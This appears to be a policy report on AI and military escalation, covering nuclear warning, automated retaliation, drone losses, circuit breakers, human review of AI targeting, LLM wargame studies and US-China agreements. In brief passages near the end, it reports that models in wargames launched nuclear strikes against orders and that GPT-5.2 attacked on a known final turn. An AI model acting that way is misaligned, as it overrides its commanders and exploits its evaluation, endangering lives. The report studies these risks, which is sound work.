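In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and helping a state's forces survive a first strike. Better sensors can also reassure governments. In the earlier example of mutual fear, each government put the chance of a planned attack at 20%, but the risk of a mistaken one raised the total to 32%, just over the 30% threshold for striking first. Reassurance that lowered the total by a few percentage points would bring it below that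 threshold.

Suppose surveillance detects preparations for 90% of planned attacks and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when no attack is planned. If it finds nothing, the chance of a planned attack falls from 20% to less than 3%, and the total chance of an attack falls to about 17%. The government can now wait. If the enemy's sensors are just as reassuring, the enemy is less likely to fire out of fear, and the total falls further.

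Leaders get this benefit only if they believe the sensors. Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three stages. At first people trust it too much. After some accidents they trust it too little, even though it has improved. Their trust matches its performance only after they gain experience with it. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. A leader in the middle stage might ignore a correct all-clear. Horowitz thinks a little excess doubt could still help protect against automation bias in missile warning.

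The more serious objection is that sensors that locate a rival's missiles can also help destroy them. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let one state disarm a nuclear rival without suffering devastating retaliation. Sensors in narrow sea passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, might detect missile submarines as they pass. Task Force Ocean, a programme of the US Navy's research office, sought to train software to track targets better than people can.

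However, disarming a rival takes far better sensors than reassurance does. For reassurance, an occasional satellite photograph of the rival's bases may be enough. But suppose an attacker has to find all 20 of a rival's mobile launchers. If sensors have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the rest, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At 95% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. The attacker's true odds might be better, because one breakthrough against camouflage could expose many launchers at once.

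Little of this has had a real test in nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp revisited their 2024 argument in June 2026 and reported that the Pentagon was still working on AI to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack, but that its main effort was elsewhere. Their hope for better nuclear warning and much of the fear about it therefore remain predictions.

### Does it help to know what AI a rival has?

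In the CSIS crisis games of early 2023, 29 national security professionals made decisions for Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. Only one of the two groups of players knew how extensively Purple used AI. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves to worsen the crisis over three rounds. In the second round, Purple's missiles killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's satellites, warning radars and airfields with conventional weapons.

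The two groups began with similar strategies, and more than 60% of players in each combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. Both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis and make room for diplomacy, and they gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war. But in the last round, the players who did not know about Purple's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks. They argued that a heavy attack might end the fighting sooner, and they were trying to make up for what they didn't know.

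Even in the first round, the less informed group had leaned towards moves that would test Purple. On a severity scale from 1 to 6, 60% of its choices were at level 3, compared with 36% of the other group's. Both groups also wanted more surveillance of Purple. Some players worried that Purple's software might classify the extra aircraft and sensors as preparation for an attack, but they sent them anyway.

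CSIS suggests that war is so rare in the historical record that an algorithm trained on that record would seldom predict war. This could prevent false alarms, but it might also cause the algorithm to miss a real attack. The outcome also depends on the designers, who could set a much higher penalty for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm.

CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but the games don't fully support this. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so there was no comparison with a rival that lacked it. With only 29 players, a sizeable difference could also easily fail to reach statistical significance. The games are better evidence that secrecy about military AI can make a war more intense once it has begun.

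Players who knew about Purple's AI were interested in attacking its decision-making systems to give people time to respond. CSIS warns that blinding a nuclear rival in this way could set off an automated retaliation system, if the rival has one.

### Making retaliation automatic

Some strategists want a system that could retaliate after a country's leaders are killed, because it would be hard to defeat. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American version of Perimeter, the Soviet system of this kind. They feared that new missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. If an enemy knew that retaliation would follow anyway, it would gain nothing from a surprise attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) reported that Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College harshly criticized the idea, largely because of the danger of an accidental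 launch. Depp and Scharre also oppose it, and would rather make American forces better able to survive an attack.

Automation might also make a threat more believable. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed enemy with nuclear attack may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat could destroy both sides. Fear of destruction would not stop a machine. Strategists compare this to two drivers heading straight for each other, one of whom throws the steering wheel out of the window so the other knows they have to swerve.

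Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested the idea on the British public and on members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin himself decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is on. The table shows how the automated threat changed people's answers.

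| | 800 adults (September 2023) | About 1,060 adults (February 2024) | 117 MPs (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No real difference (about 39% for both threats) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

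In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed defying an automated threat, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary one. The second survey used milder wording and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. There were too few MPs to split into groups, so each MP considered both threats, in random order.

The MPs' answers are puzzling because they were more willing to back down from a threat they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down.

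In their August 2026 essay *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. However, only the first survey clearly found both effects. The scenario also assumed that a government could prove it had switched such a system on, and it is doubtful that a real government could.

The greater problem is that a threat nobody can stop is more believable, but it also can't be stopped after a false alarm. Suppose there is a 45% chance that NATO defies Putin's threat, and a 30% chance that he would then carry it out. If NATO holds back, there is still a 2% chance of a false alarm, but Putin would recognise 95% of false alarms. The chance of nuclear use is about 14%. Now suppose a machine would carry out the threat 95% of the time and respond to every false alarm. Even if the chance of NATO defying the threat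 fell to 36%, the chance of nuclear use would rise to about 35%. The chance of defiance would have to fall to about 12% before the machine made nuclear use less likely.

These invented figures illustrate how a threat can work better and still be more dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident may be part of why the threat works, because a frightened opponent has one more reason to give way. In their scenario, an invader benefits. Peters (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how crises escalate, but thinks the risks of giving people a smaller role in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

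### Losing a machine instead of a crew

The evidence that uncrewed aircraft can make escalation less likely is stronger because it includes real incidents. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. The following month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether having a crew aboard a downed aircraft affects how people respond to the attack. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, each with 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four randomly chosen teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people aboard.

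All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. Those four preferred diplomatic protests, a show of force or fighter escorts for later flights. They joked about sending the enemy a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to respond, because they thought doing nothing would invite more attacks.

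Seven games are very few, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group. A survey of 158 US military officers found that they also favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone don't explain the difference. Presidents may choose differently from officers, though. After North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States sent large forces to the area but did not attack.

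Donald Trump faced this choice on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down a Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone worth about $130 million, over the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone was in its airspace, while the US military said it was in international airspace, according to Shahla, Fattah and Talev (2019). Trump said it made a "big, big difference" that nobody was aboard, according to MPR News' *Iran shoots down U.S. spy drone* (2019). He also suspected that somebody in Iran had made a mistake.

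Trump nevertheless came close to attacking. Rappler reported that he tweeted he had called off strikes on three sites ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him about 150 people would die. He said this was not "proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He told NBC, in an interview reprinted by the United States Institute of Peace, that he had never given final approval. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The drone's lack of a crew probably helped to prevent the strikes, but the Pentagon still prepared them, and the number of Iranians who would have died also mattered to Trump.

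Leaders who have less to lose may take more risks. Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. In a separate wargame that Lin-Greenberg ran, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, the book describes such uses of drones as creating "new rungs on the escalation ladder".

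More frequent incidents could cancel out the benefit if there are enough of them. If crewed aircraft are involved in two incidents a year, and each has a 10% chance of leading to wider fighting, the risk over the year is 19%. If drones cut the chance to 2% but lead to ten incidents, the risk is 18%, and with twenty incidents it is 33%. The chance per incident might also rise above 2%, since Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to wear down a state's patience, especially if it has few drones.

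### When AI should calm a crisis

Extra time should help a leader most when a missile's flight time sets the deadline and the leader's forces could survive the attack, since waiting is then less dangerous. In a conventional fight, faster planning is more likely to lead to faster attacks, unless both sides have some other reason to wait.

Better sensing should calm a crisis when both sides have it and neither can use it to destroy the other's nuclear forces. It becomes dangerous when one side is far ahead, or when the other has few weapons and cannot hide them. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might feel vulnerable enough to be tempted by automation. They could gain a lot from reliable warning, but they also have the most to fear from a rival's sensors. The same technology could therefore make the United States and Russia more secure and a smaller nuclear power less secure.

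Automated retaliation is most likely to prevent war if it responds only to nuclear explosions that have already happened, and if the enemy knows about it. A system that fires when it detects aircraft or missiles, as in the Estonian scenario, is much easier to set off by mistake. The threat of retaliation makes war less likely when it deters a nuclear attack, but it may encourage an invader when it protects an invasion.

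Drones should reduce escalation when incidents are rare and people decide how to respond. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to decide, and Trump had several hours. If a swarm automatically returns fire when it loses a drone, nobody can decide first that the drone wasn't worth fighting over.

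## Which safeguards can armed forces build into their systems and staff work?

Armed forces can build in a pause that stops a drone swarm from firing after it loses a drone, because people need that time to decide whether the loss is worth fighting over. They can also change how staff check AI outputs and how much a system is rewarded for recommending force. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards, and hardly ever with soldiers.

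### Stopping an exchange before it grows

A military circuit breaker would pause automatic attacks when fighting intensifies too quickly, much as a five-second trading halt steadied the futures market during the 2010 Flash Crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes an "escalation metric" that combines the number of combatants, the spread of battlefronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems would pause or scale back their attacks. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could still see what was happening.

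Those measures would change too slowly to stop two swarms that can use up their weapons within a minute. A breaker for a swarm would need a trigger based on something the swarm's own software can count, such as shots fired in the last ten seconds. The Belfer Center describes automated warning systems that can pause engagements when they detect risk factors. In the earlier model of an exchange that grows seventeenfold in a minute, a breaker set at twice the strength of the first attack would trip after 16 seconds.

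American stock exchanges already had circuit breakers that halt the whole market, and after 2010 they added others that halt trading in individual shares. A navy could similarly halt one group of drones while leaving the fleet's missile defences on.

A simpler method is to set limits on a weapon's area, duration and number of attacks before releasing it. A boundary can keep a swarm away from a neutral country. A 20-minute limit forces the commander to decide again with newer information. If two swarms from the model could each fire only ten shots, the exchange would end after about 20 seconds. These limits work even if the software fails to detect that the fighting is escalating. But they don't prevent a first mistaken shot, and one missile that hits a destroyer may be enough to start a war.

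Commanders can also require a pause and a fresh order before anyone crosses a set threshold, such as the first strike on enemy territory or the first use of a new type of weapon. In Bosnia, such a rule might have led somebody to ask how Serbian leaders would interpret a Tomahawk strike. When a missile hit a Polish village in 2022, governments took a day to establish where it had probably come from. That shows the value of waiting, but those governments were not under attack, and forces that are may have less time.

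### What a pause can cost

A side that pauses alone may lose forces. Suppose its drone swarm detects what may be an attack. If the attack is real, the side loses five drones by pausing. If it is a false alarm, firing back starts a needless fight in which the side loses 25. Pausing saves drones on average whenever the chance of a false alarm is above one in six. If the enemy could destroy 25 drones during the pause, that chance would have to be above one in two. The case for pausing would be stronger if the harm of a wider war were counted, or if automatic defences kept shooting down incoming missiles during the pause.

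An enemy who learns what trips the circuit breaker can exploit it. If the limit is 20 shots a minute, the enemy can fire 19 a minute, or 1,140 an hour. A second limit on the hourly total would catch that, but the enemy might then trip the breaker on purpose and advance during the pause. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests including subtler forms of aggression in the metric and letting defenders respond in proportion. It accepts that defenders may still suffer short-term defeats and considers this worthwhile to keep a skirmish from becoming a war, though the army that suffers them may disagree.

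Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to exploit. But the enemy might then mistake a pause for a malfunction or a trick, and neither government could check that the other had a breaker. A shared breaker would need an agreement between states. The centre also wants the Pentagon to simulate breakers before relying on them. That would be a useful start, since nobody seems to have published a trial of one.

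### Checking what AI writes

Biased judgement needs different safeguards, and the United States already has written rules for many of them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts, with some exceptions, to include sourcing information in every version of a report they send out, with a numbered note for each source cited. In December 2024 ODNI added a standard for citing AI-generated material, according to Federal News Network.

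In the earlier example, such notes would have shown the commander that all three AI summaries relied on one informant. A useful label shows which sentences a model wrote and which original source supports each claim. A label reading only "written with AI" would not have helped the commander, and readers would soon ignore it if most reports carried one.

ODNI's rules existed before the false report about the Chinese ship. They bind the intelligence agencies, but it is unclear from public accounts whether they covered an analyst at Special Operations Command or whether the analyst followed them.

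Secrecy can also make it harder to trace intelligence to its source. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that Air Force special operations troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to turn top secret intelligence into a secret version within seconds, so that drone operators could use it. Lowering a report's classification usually means removing details that could expose a source. The operators get the intelligence sooner but may have less information to check it with. Giving each source a code number could at least show them when two reports rely on the same source.

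Someone still has to open each cited source, because language models sometimes invent citations. Agahi describes missile-warning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the US Space Force reject false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software might compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles. But if a check relies on the same faulty satellite as the warning, it will fail too.

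The raw evidence may also be fake. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that his staff had pranked him with AI deepfakes that outsiders probably couldn't have spotted. An unnamed counter-intelligence official warned in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that every source would become "increasingly suspect". The best protection is a second source of a different kind, which the enemy would have to fake separately. Distrusting every source would also be dangerous, because a frightened government could then dismiss evidence that no attack is coming.

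### Alternatives, uncertainty and training

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) require analysts to consider plausible alternative explanations, especially when an unlikely event could have serious consequences. Analysts should also name evidence that would change their conclusion. For the trucks near the strait, an analyst would have to consider coastal defence and an exercise as well as an attack. The analyst might note that fuel deliveries would make an attack more likely, while tents would make it less likely.

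Staff who use a language model to test their view may learn more by asking it for a fair sample of the evidence on file than by asking it to argue against them. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people did better with random examples than with ones chosen to contradict their guesses.

The standards also define terms for probability, such as "likely" (55% to 80%) and "very likely" (80% to 95%). Analysts must keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence, because a 60% estimate based on one blurred photograph deserves less trust than one based on ten good sources. A report on the truck might therefore call it a likely launcher, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the only image was taken at dusk.

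A displayed percentage can be wrong. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, the Pentagon's Maven system identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30%. A figure based on clear-weather tests would mislead an officer operating in snow, so the display should use results from similar conditions, or show that none exist.

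Training may help people judge when to trust such figures. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft identification test described earlier to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after advice only about 60% as often as the civilians did. They were also almost twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, a distinction that made little difference to the civilians.

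Well-trained officers should behave this way, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 52% for the civilians, who could have done about as well by guessing. People who can recognise an aircraft need less advice. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

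### Why human approval can fail

Many proposed safeguards rely on a person to approve or refuse what the machine recommends. That person can prevent a mistake only if they have enough time to look for it, enough information to recognise it and the authority to stop the action.

Reviewers may have little time to check each target in a large campaign. Just Security cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that AI tools helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the Iran war, or about one every three minutes. Ten reviewers working around the clock would have had 29 minutes for each target. That might be enough for an airbase that analysts had studied for years, but not for a building whose database entry was out of date.

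In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure did not make people follow wrong AI advice more often, though it appeared to make the consequences worse. Help from the AI also seemed to offset some of the general loss of accuracy under time pressure. Both findings come from medicine, and the way the researchers simulated time pressure may have affected the results.

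A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation doesn't have enough information to judge whether to reject it. More reliable software can make human review less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped looking for mistakes.

More time to review each target also won't help if the rules already accept the error. Early reports suggested that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve each target from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If so, a careful reviewer who applied the rules would have approved the same uncertain targets.

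Safeguards also depend on who has the authority to override a warning. According to Just Security, the most recent reporting on the school in Minab indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, although the Pentagon has not publicly completed its investigation. A warning is only advisory if a commander can set it aside without giving a reason. A stronger rule would stop the strike until somebody had resolved the warning or a more senior officer had taken responsibility for overriding it.

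Reviewers also need to know that refusing won't harm their careers. A delayed strike is visible the same day, but nobody may ever learn that a refusal prevented a disaster. An unnamed Pentagon official told AP that the department's aim was to find targets and strike them faster. A junior officer would have trouble reconciling that aim with the warning from Bradley, whose command had produced the false report on the Chinese ship, that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI in lethal operations.

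Armed forces can check whether human reviewers catch the software's errors by comparing its error rate with the rate at which reviewers reject its recommendations. If testing shows that 5% of recommendations are wrong but reviewers reject only 0.5% of all recommendations, at least nine out of ten errors are getting through. Planting known errors in exercises would show which ones reviewers miss.

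### When should a system ask a person?

Reviewers would have more time if software referred only the difficult cases to them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied when language models do this. They use "escalate" to mean referring a decision to a person, not widening a conflict.

Their rule compares two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is right, *W* the cost of a wrong action and *L* the cost of a person's time. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, while referring the matter costs *L*. The model should therefore ask a person whenever

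*p* < 1 − *L*/*W*.

If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

The researchers tested eight models on civilian decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Without instructions about costs, GPT-5-nano referred half its decisions when its accuracy was about 91%. The larger GPT-5-mini referred half only when its accuracy was about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Across all conditions, the eight models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of cases.

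The researchers then told two models that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, gave them more opportunity to reason, or did both. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and asking.

| Help given | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Statement of the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

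Further training worked best. After the team trained Qwen on worked examples of the calculation, the model chose correctly in all but one borderline case, even though the tests included a type of decision that was not in its training. But these tests gave the model a figure for its likely accuracy. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, and its success rate fell to about 84%.

In a crisis, nobody can supply a reliable figure. If a mistaken strike is 1,000 times worse than taking up an officer's time, the system should ask unless it is at least 99.9% likely to be right. Few records could justify that much confidence, so a cautious system would refer almost everything to reviewers, who would again have too little time. The rule works better for frequent, less dangerous tasks, such as deciding which images an analyst should see, because staff can measure the software's accuracy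 there.

### Costs, constraints and longer simulations

A military planning system could be trained the same way, with a penalty for widening a war, but nobody seems to have published a test of one. *Act or Escalate?* suggests that a model can learn to apply a stated penalty accurately when someone supplies the probability. It doesn't show how to estimate the probability that a particular strike will start a larger war.

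Fixed limits, such as a ban on flying through closed airspace, avoid that problem for some actions. Commanders can also restrict what they use AI for. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes banning AI from nuclear launch decisions even under human oversight, and banning "AI generals" that direct human soldiers. An armed force could adopt either ban without waiting for a treaty. It would still have to define the line between advice and a decision, because a model that drafts a president's options can influence the choice without making it.

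Longer simulations would let the enemy's retaliation count against an attack. Hiding the final turn would also stop a model from attacking when it knows no reply can follow, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's game. But if the simulation has a 5% chance of ending after each turn, a loss 30 turns later has only about a 21% chance of occurring before the end. The random ending has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.95 per turn. A better design would continue the simulation for a fixed period after the apparent end and include losses from that period in the score.

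### Can simple instructions make a model more restrained?

A user who cannot retrain a language model can still change its settings and instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested such changes in a version of Rivera and colleagues' 14-day wargame. A small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight nations from a peaceful start. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

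The researchers ran ten games for each treatment. Some treatments lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Others added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

| Treatment | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
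| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Request to balance goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Request to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The last two treatments made the model write out its private thoughts before acting, which seems to have worked better than giving it facts about escalation. The nations still became more aggressive over the 14 days under every treatment, but with the lowest temperature or the de-escalation request, scores on the last day were about 40% lower than in the original version.

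There were no nuclear attacks in the games with the de-escalation request, but the original version had only about six across its ten games. If all six had occurred in two of those games, there would be an 11% chance of seeing none in another ten games even without the new instructions.

Lowering a model's temperature makes its most likely choices even more likely. As a simplification, suppose a model chooses among whole actions, with a 70% chance of waiting, 25% of a blockade and 5% of a nuclear strike. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The chance of waiting rises to 88%, and the chance of a nuclear strike falls below 0.5%. But if the model has a 60% chance of attacking and a 40% chance of waiting, the same change raises the chance of attack to 69%, and at a temperature close to zero the model would attack every time.

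Results from stronger models suggest that lowering the temperature would help some models more than others. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues found that 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came on questions where it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run. Less randomness might remove many of those recommendations. Gemini gave the most consistent answers of the eight models and recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

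Elbaum and Panter chose a small model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to control, and they argue that more sophisticated models should respond even better to a request to de-escalate. Stronger models usually follow instructions more reliably, but they may also have dispositions that are harder to change, or pursue a goal that conflicts with the request. In Payne's game, the models never chose even a symbolic concession, and in the 2025 tests by Xu and colleagues, some models launched nuclear strikes against orders. Neither experiment tested the de-escalation request, so its effect on these models is unknown.

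### Softer advice and better advice

A lower escalation score doesn't show that the advice is good, because a model that recommended giving in to every threat would score very well in Elbaum and Panter's game. They didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, and they point out that "not all escalation is undesirable".

Suppose that in 70 of 100 crises, the other side is frightened and will attack only if provoked. In the other 30, it is an aggressor and will attack unless someone threatens to resist. A model that always recommends concessions avoids war in 70 crises, while one that always recommends threats avoids war in 30. The first model is better on average but gives bad advice to every government facing an aggressor. A good adviser would distinguish the two situations, but an escalation score cannot measure whether a model does so.

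If 50 words of instructions can make a model more restrained, a different 50 may make it more aggressive, and a commander who has already decided to attack may prefer the aggressive version. An armed force that relies on such instructions would need to record them and control who can change them.

### Testing before deployment

Tests of a model should include both crises in which restraint invites an attack and crises in which force provokes one. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question repeatedly, shuffling the options, changing the country that the model advises, and checking whether the listed options leave out answers the model would otherwise give. Repetition matters most for rare, dangerous advice. If a model recommends a nuclear strike 2% of the time, five runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it, and it takes 149 runs to reach a 95% chance.

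Testers should also test the complete system that officers will use, since its instructions, documents and tools may change how the underlying model behaves. Test prompts should be worded like real staff work, because some models that refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike will order one in a game. Each new version needs its own test because an update could change the results.

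Jensen's team collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, which suggests that an armed force could run a large automated test of the software alone within the 30 days that the Pentagon's strategy allows for adopting a new model. The force would need trials with officers to find out whether they notice bad advice and feel free to reject it.

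## What have states agreed to do about AI and escalation, and what else is proposed?

A navy can limit its own drones but not a rival's, and no treaty yet deals specifically with military AI. Governments have instead made political promises to one another and written rules for their own forces. The laws of war still apply when an army uses AI, but they are mainly meant to limit suffering in war and do little to stop a crisis from growing.

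### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning to hand that decision to machines, so the promise required little change from either. It could still be useful, because a state that thinks its rival has automated retaliation has more reason to fear a false alarm. But the leaders did not define control or provide for inspections.

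Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022, covering every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could include the software that shapes a warning. Russia joined neither promise.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised in its own 2022 policy to keep a human in the loop for missile launches, so its vote shows that a government may accept a principle and still reject other states' attempts to put it in writing.

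A defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The act sets no penalty for breaching this policy. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

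### Promises about other military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states promise to test systems throughout their working lives, train staff to guard against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first draft also included human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version did not.

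A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has lost support from the largest military powers. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, accepted a more detailed "blueprint" that restored the promise on nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not.

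National rules can be more specific. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. A person doesn't have to approve each attack, although people often think the directive requires this. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions.

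A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some systems, including supervised defences that protect a ship or base against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Because the directive isn't a statute, the board that the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy set up to remove "blockers" might be able to waive parts of it too.

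### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two agreements relevant to escalation. China and the United States would hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, and their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese statement on the visit as light on details.

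*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) shows that the two governments published almost identical wording on the AI channel, except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing wrote "AI". The Trump administration uses the terms interchangeably, but the difference could matter if an officer had to decide whether a crashed drone was an "SI incident". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

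Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that the two militaries would sign their memorandum "as soon as possible". Seven weeks later they were still negotiating. Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian-language *The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents*, cites a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the US administration had slowed the talks.

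Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI, but he has described the agreement's scope in different ways. In one description, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), people should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". Read literally, that would rule out the automatic missile defences that warships have carried for decades. In another, the agreement covers only the launch of a "major military operation", which would still allow a drone swarm to return fire without human involvement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

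Neither version would have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship that spring, because people planned and approved that operation.

Vladimir Putin joined the two presidents in Shenzhen. The three countries promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but made no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). Those talks would be an obvious place to ask Russia to make the same promise that China and the United States made in Lima.

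### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that the conference left open whether the text would be binding.

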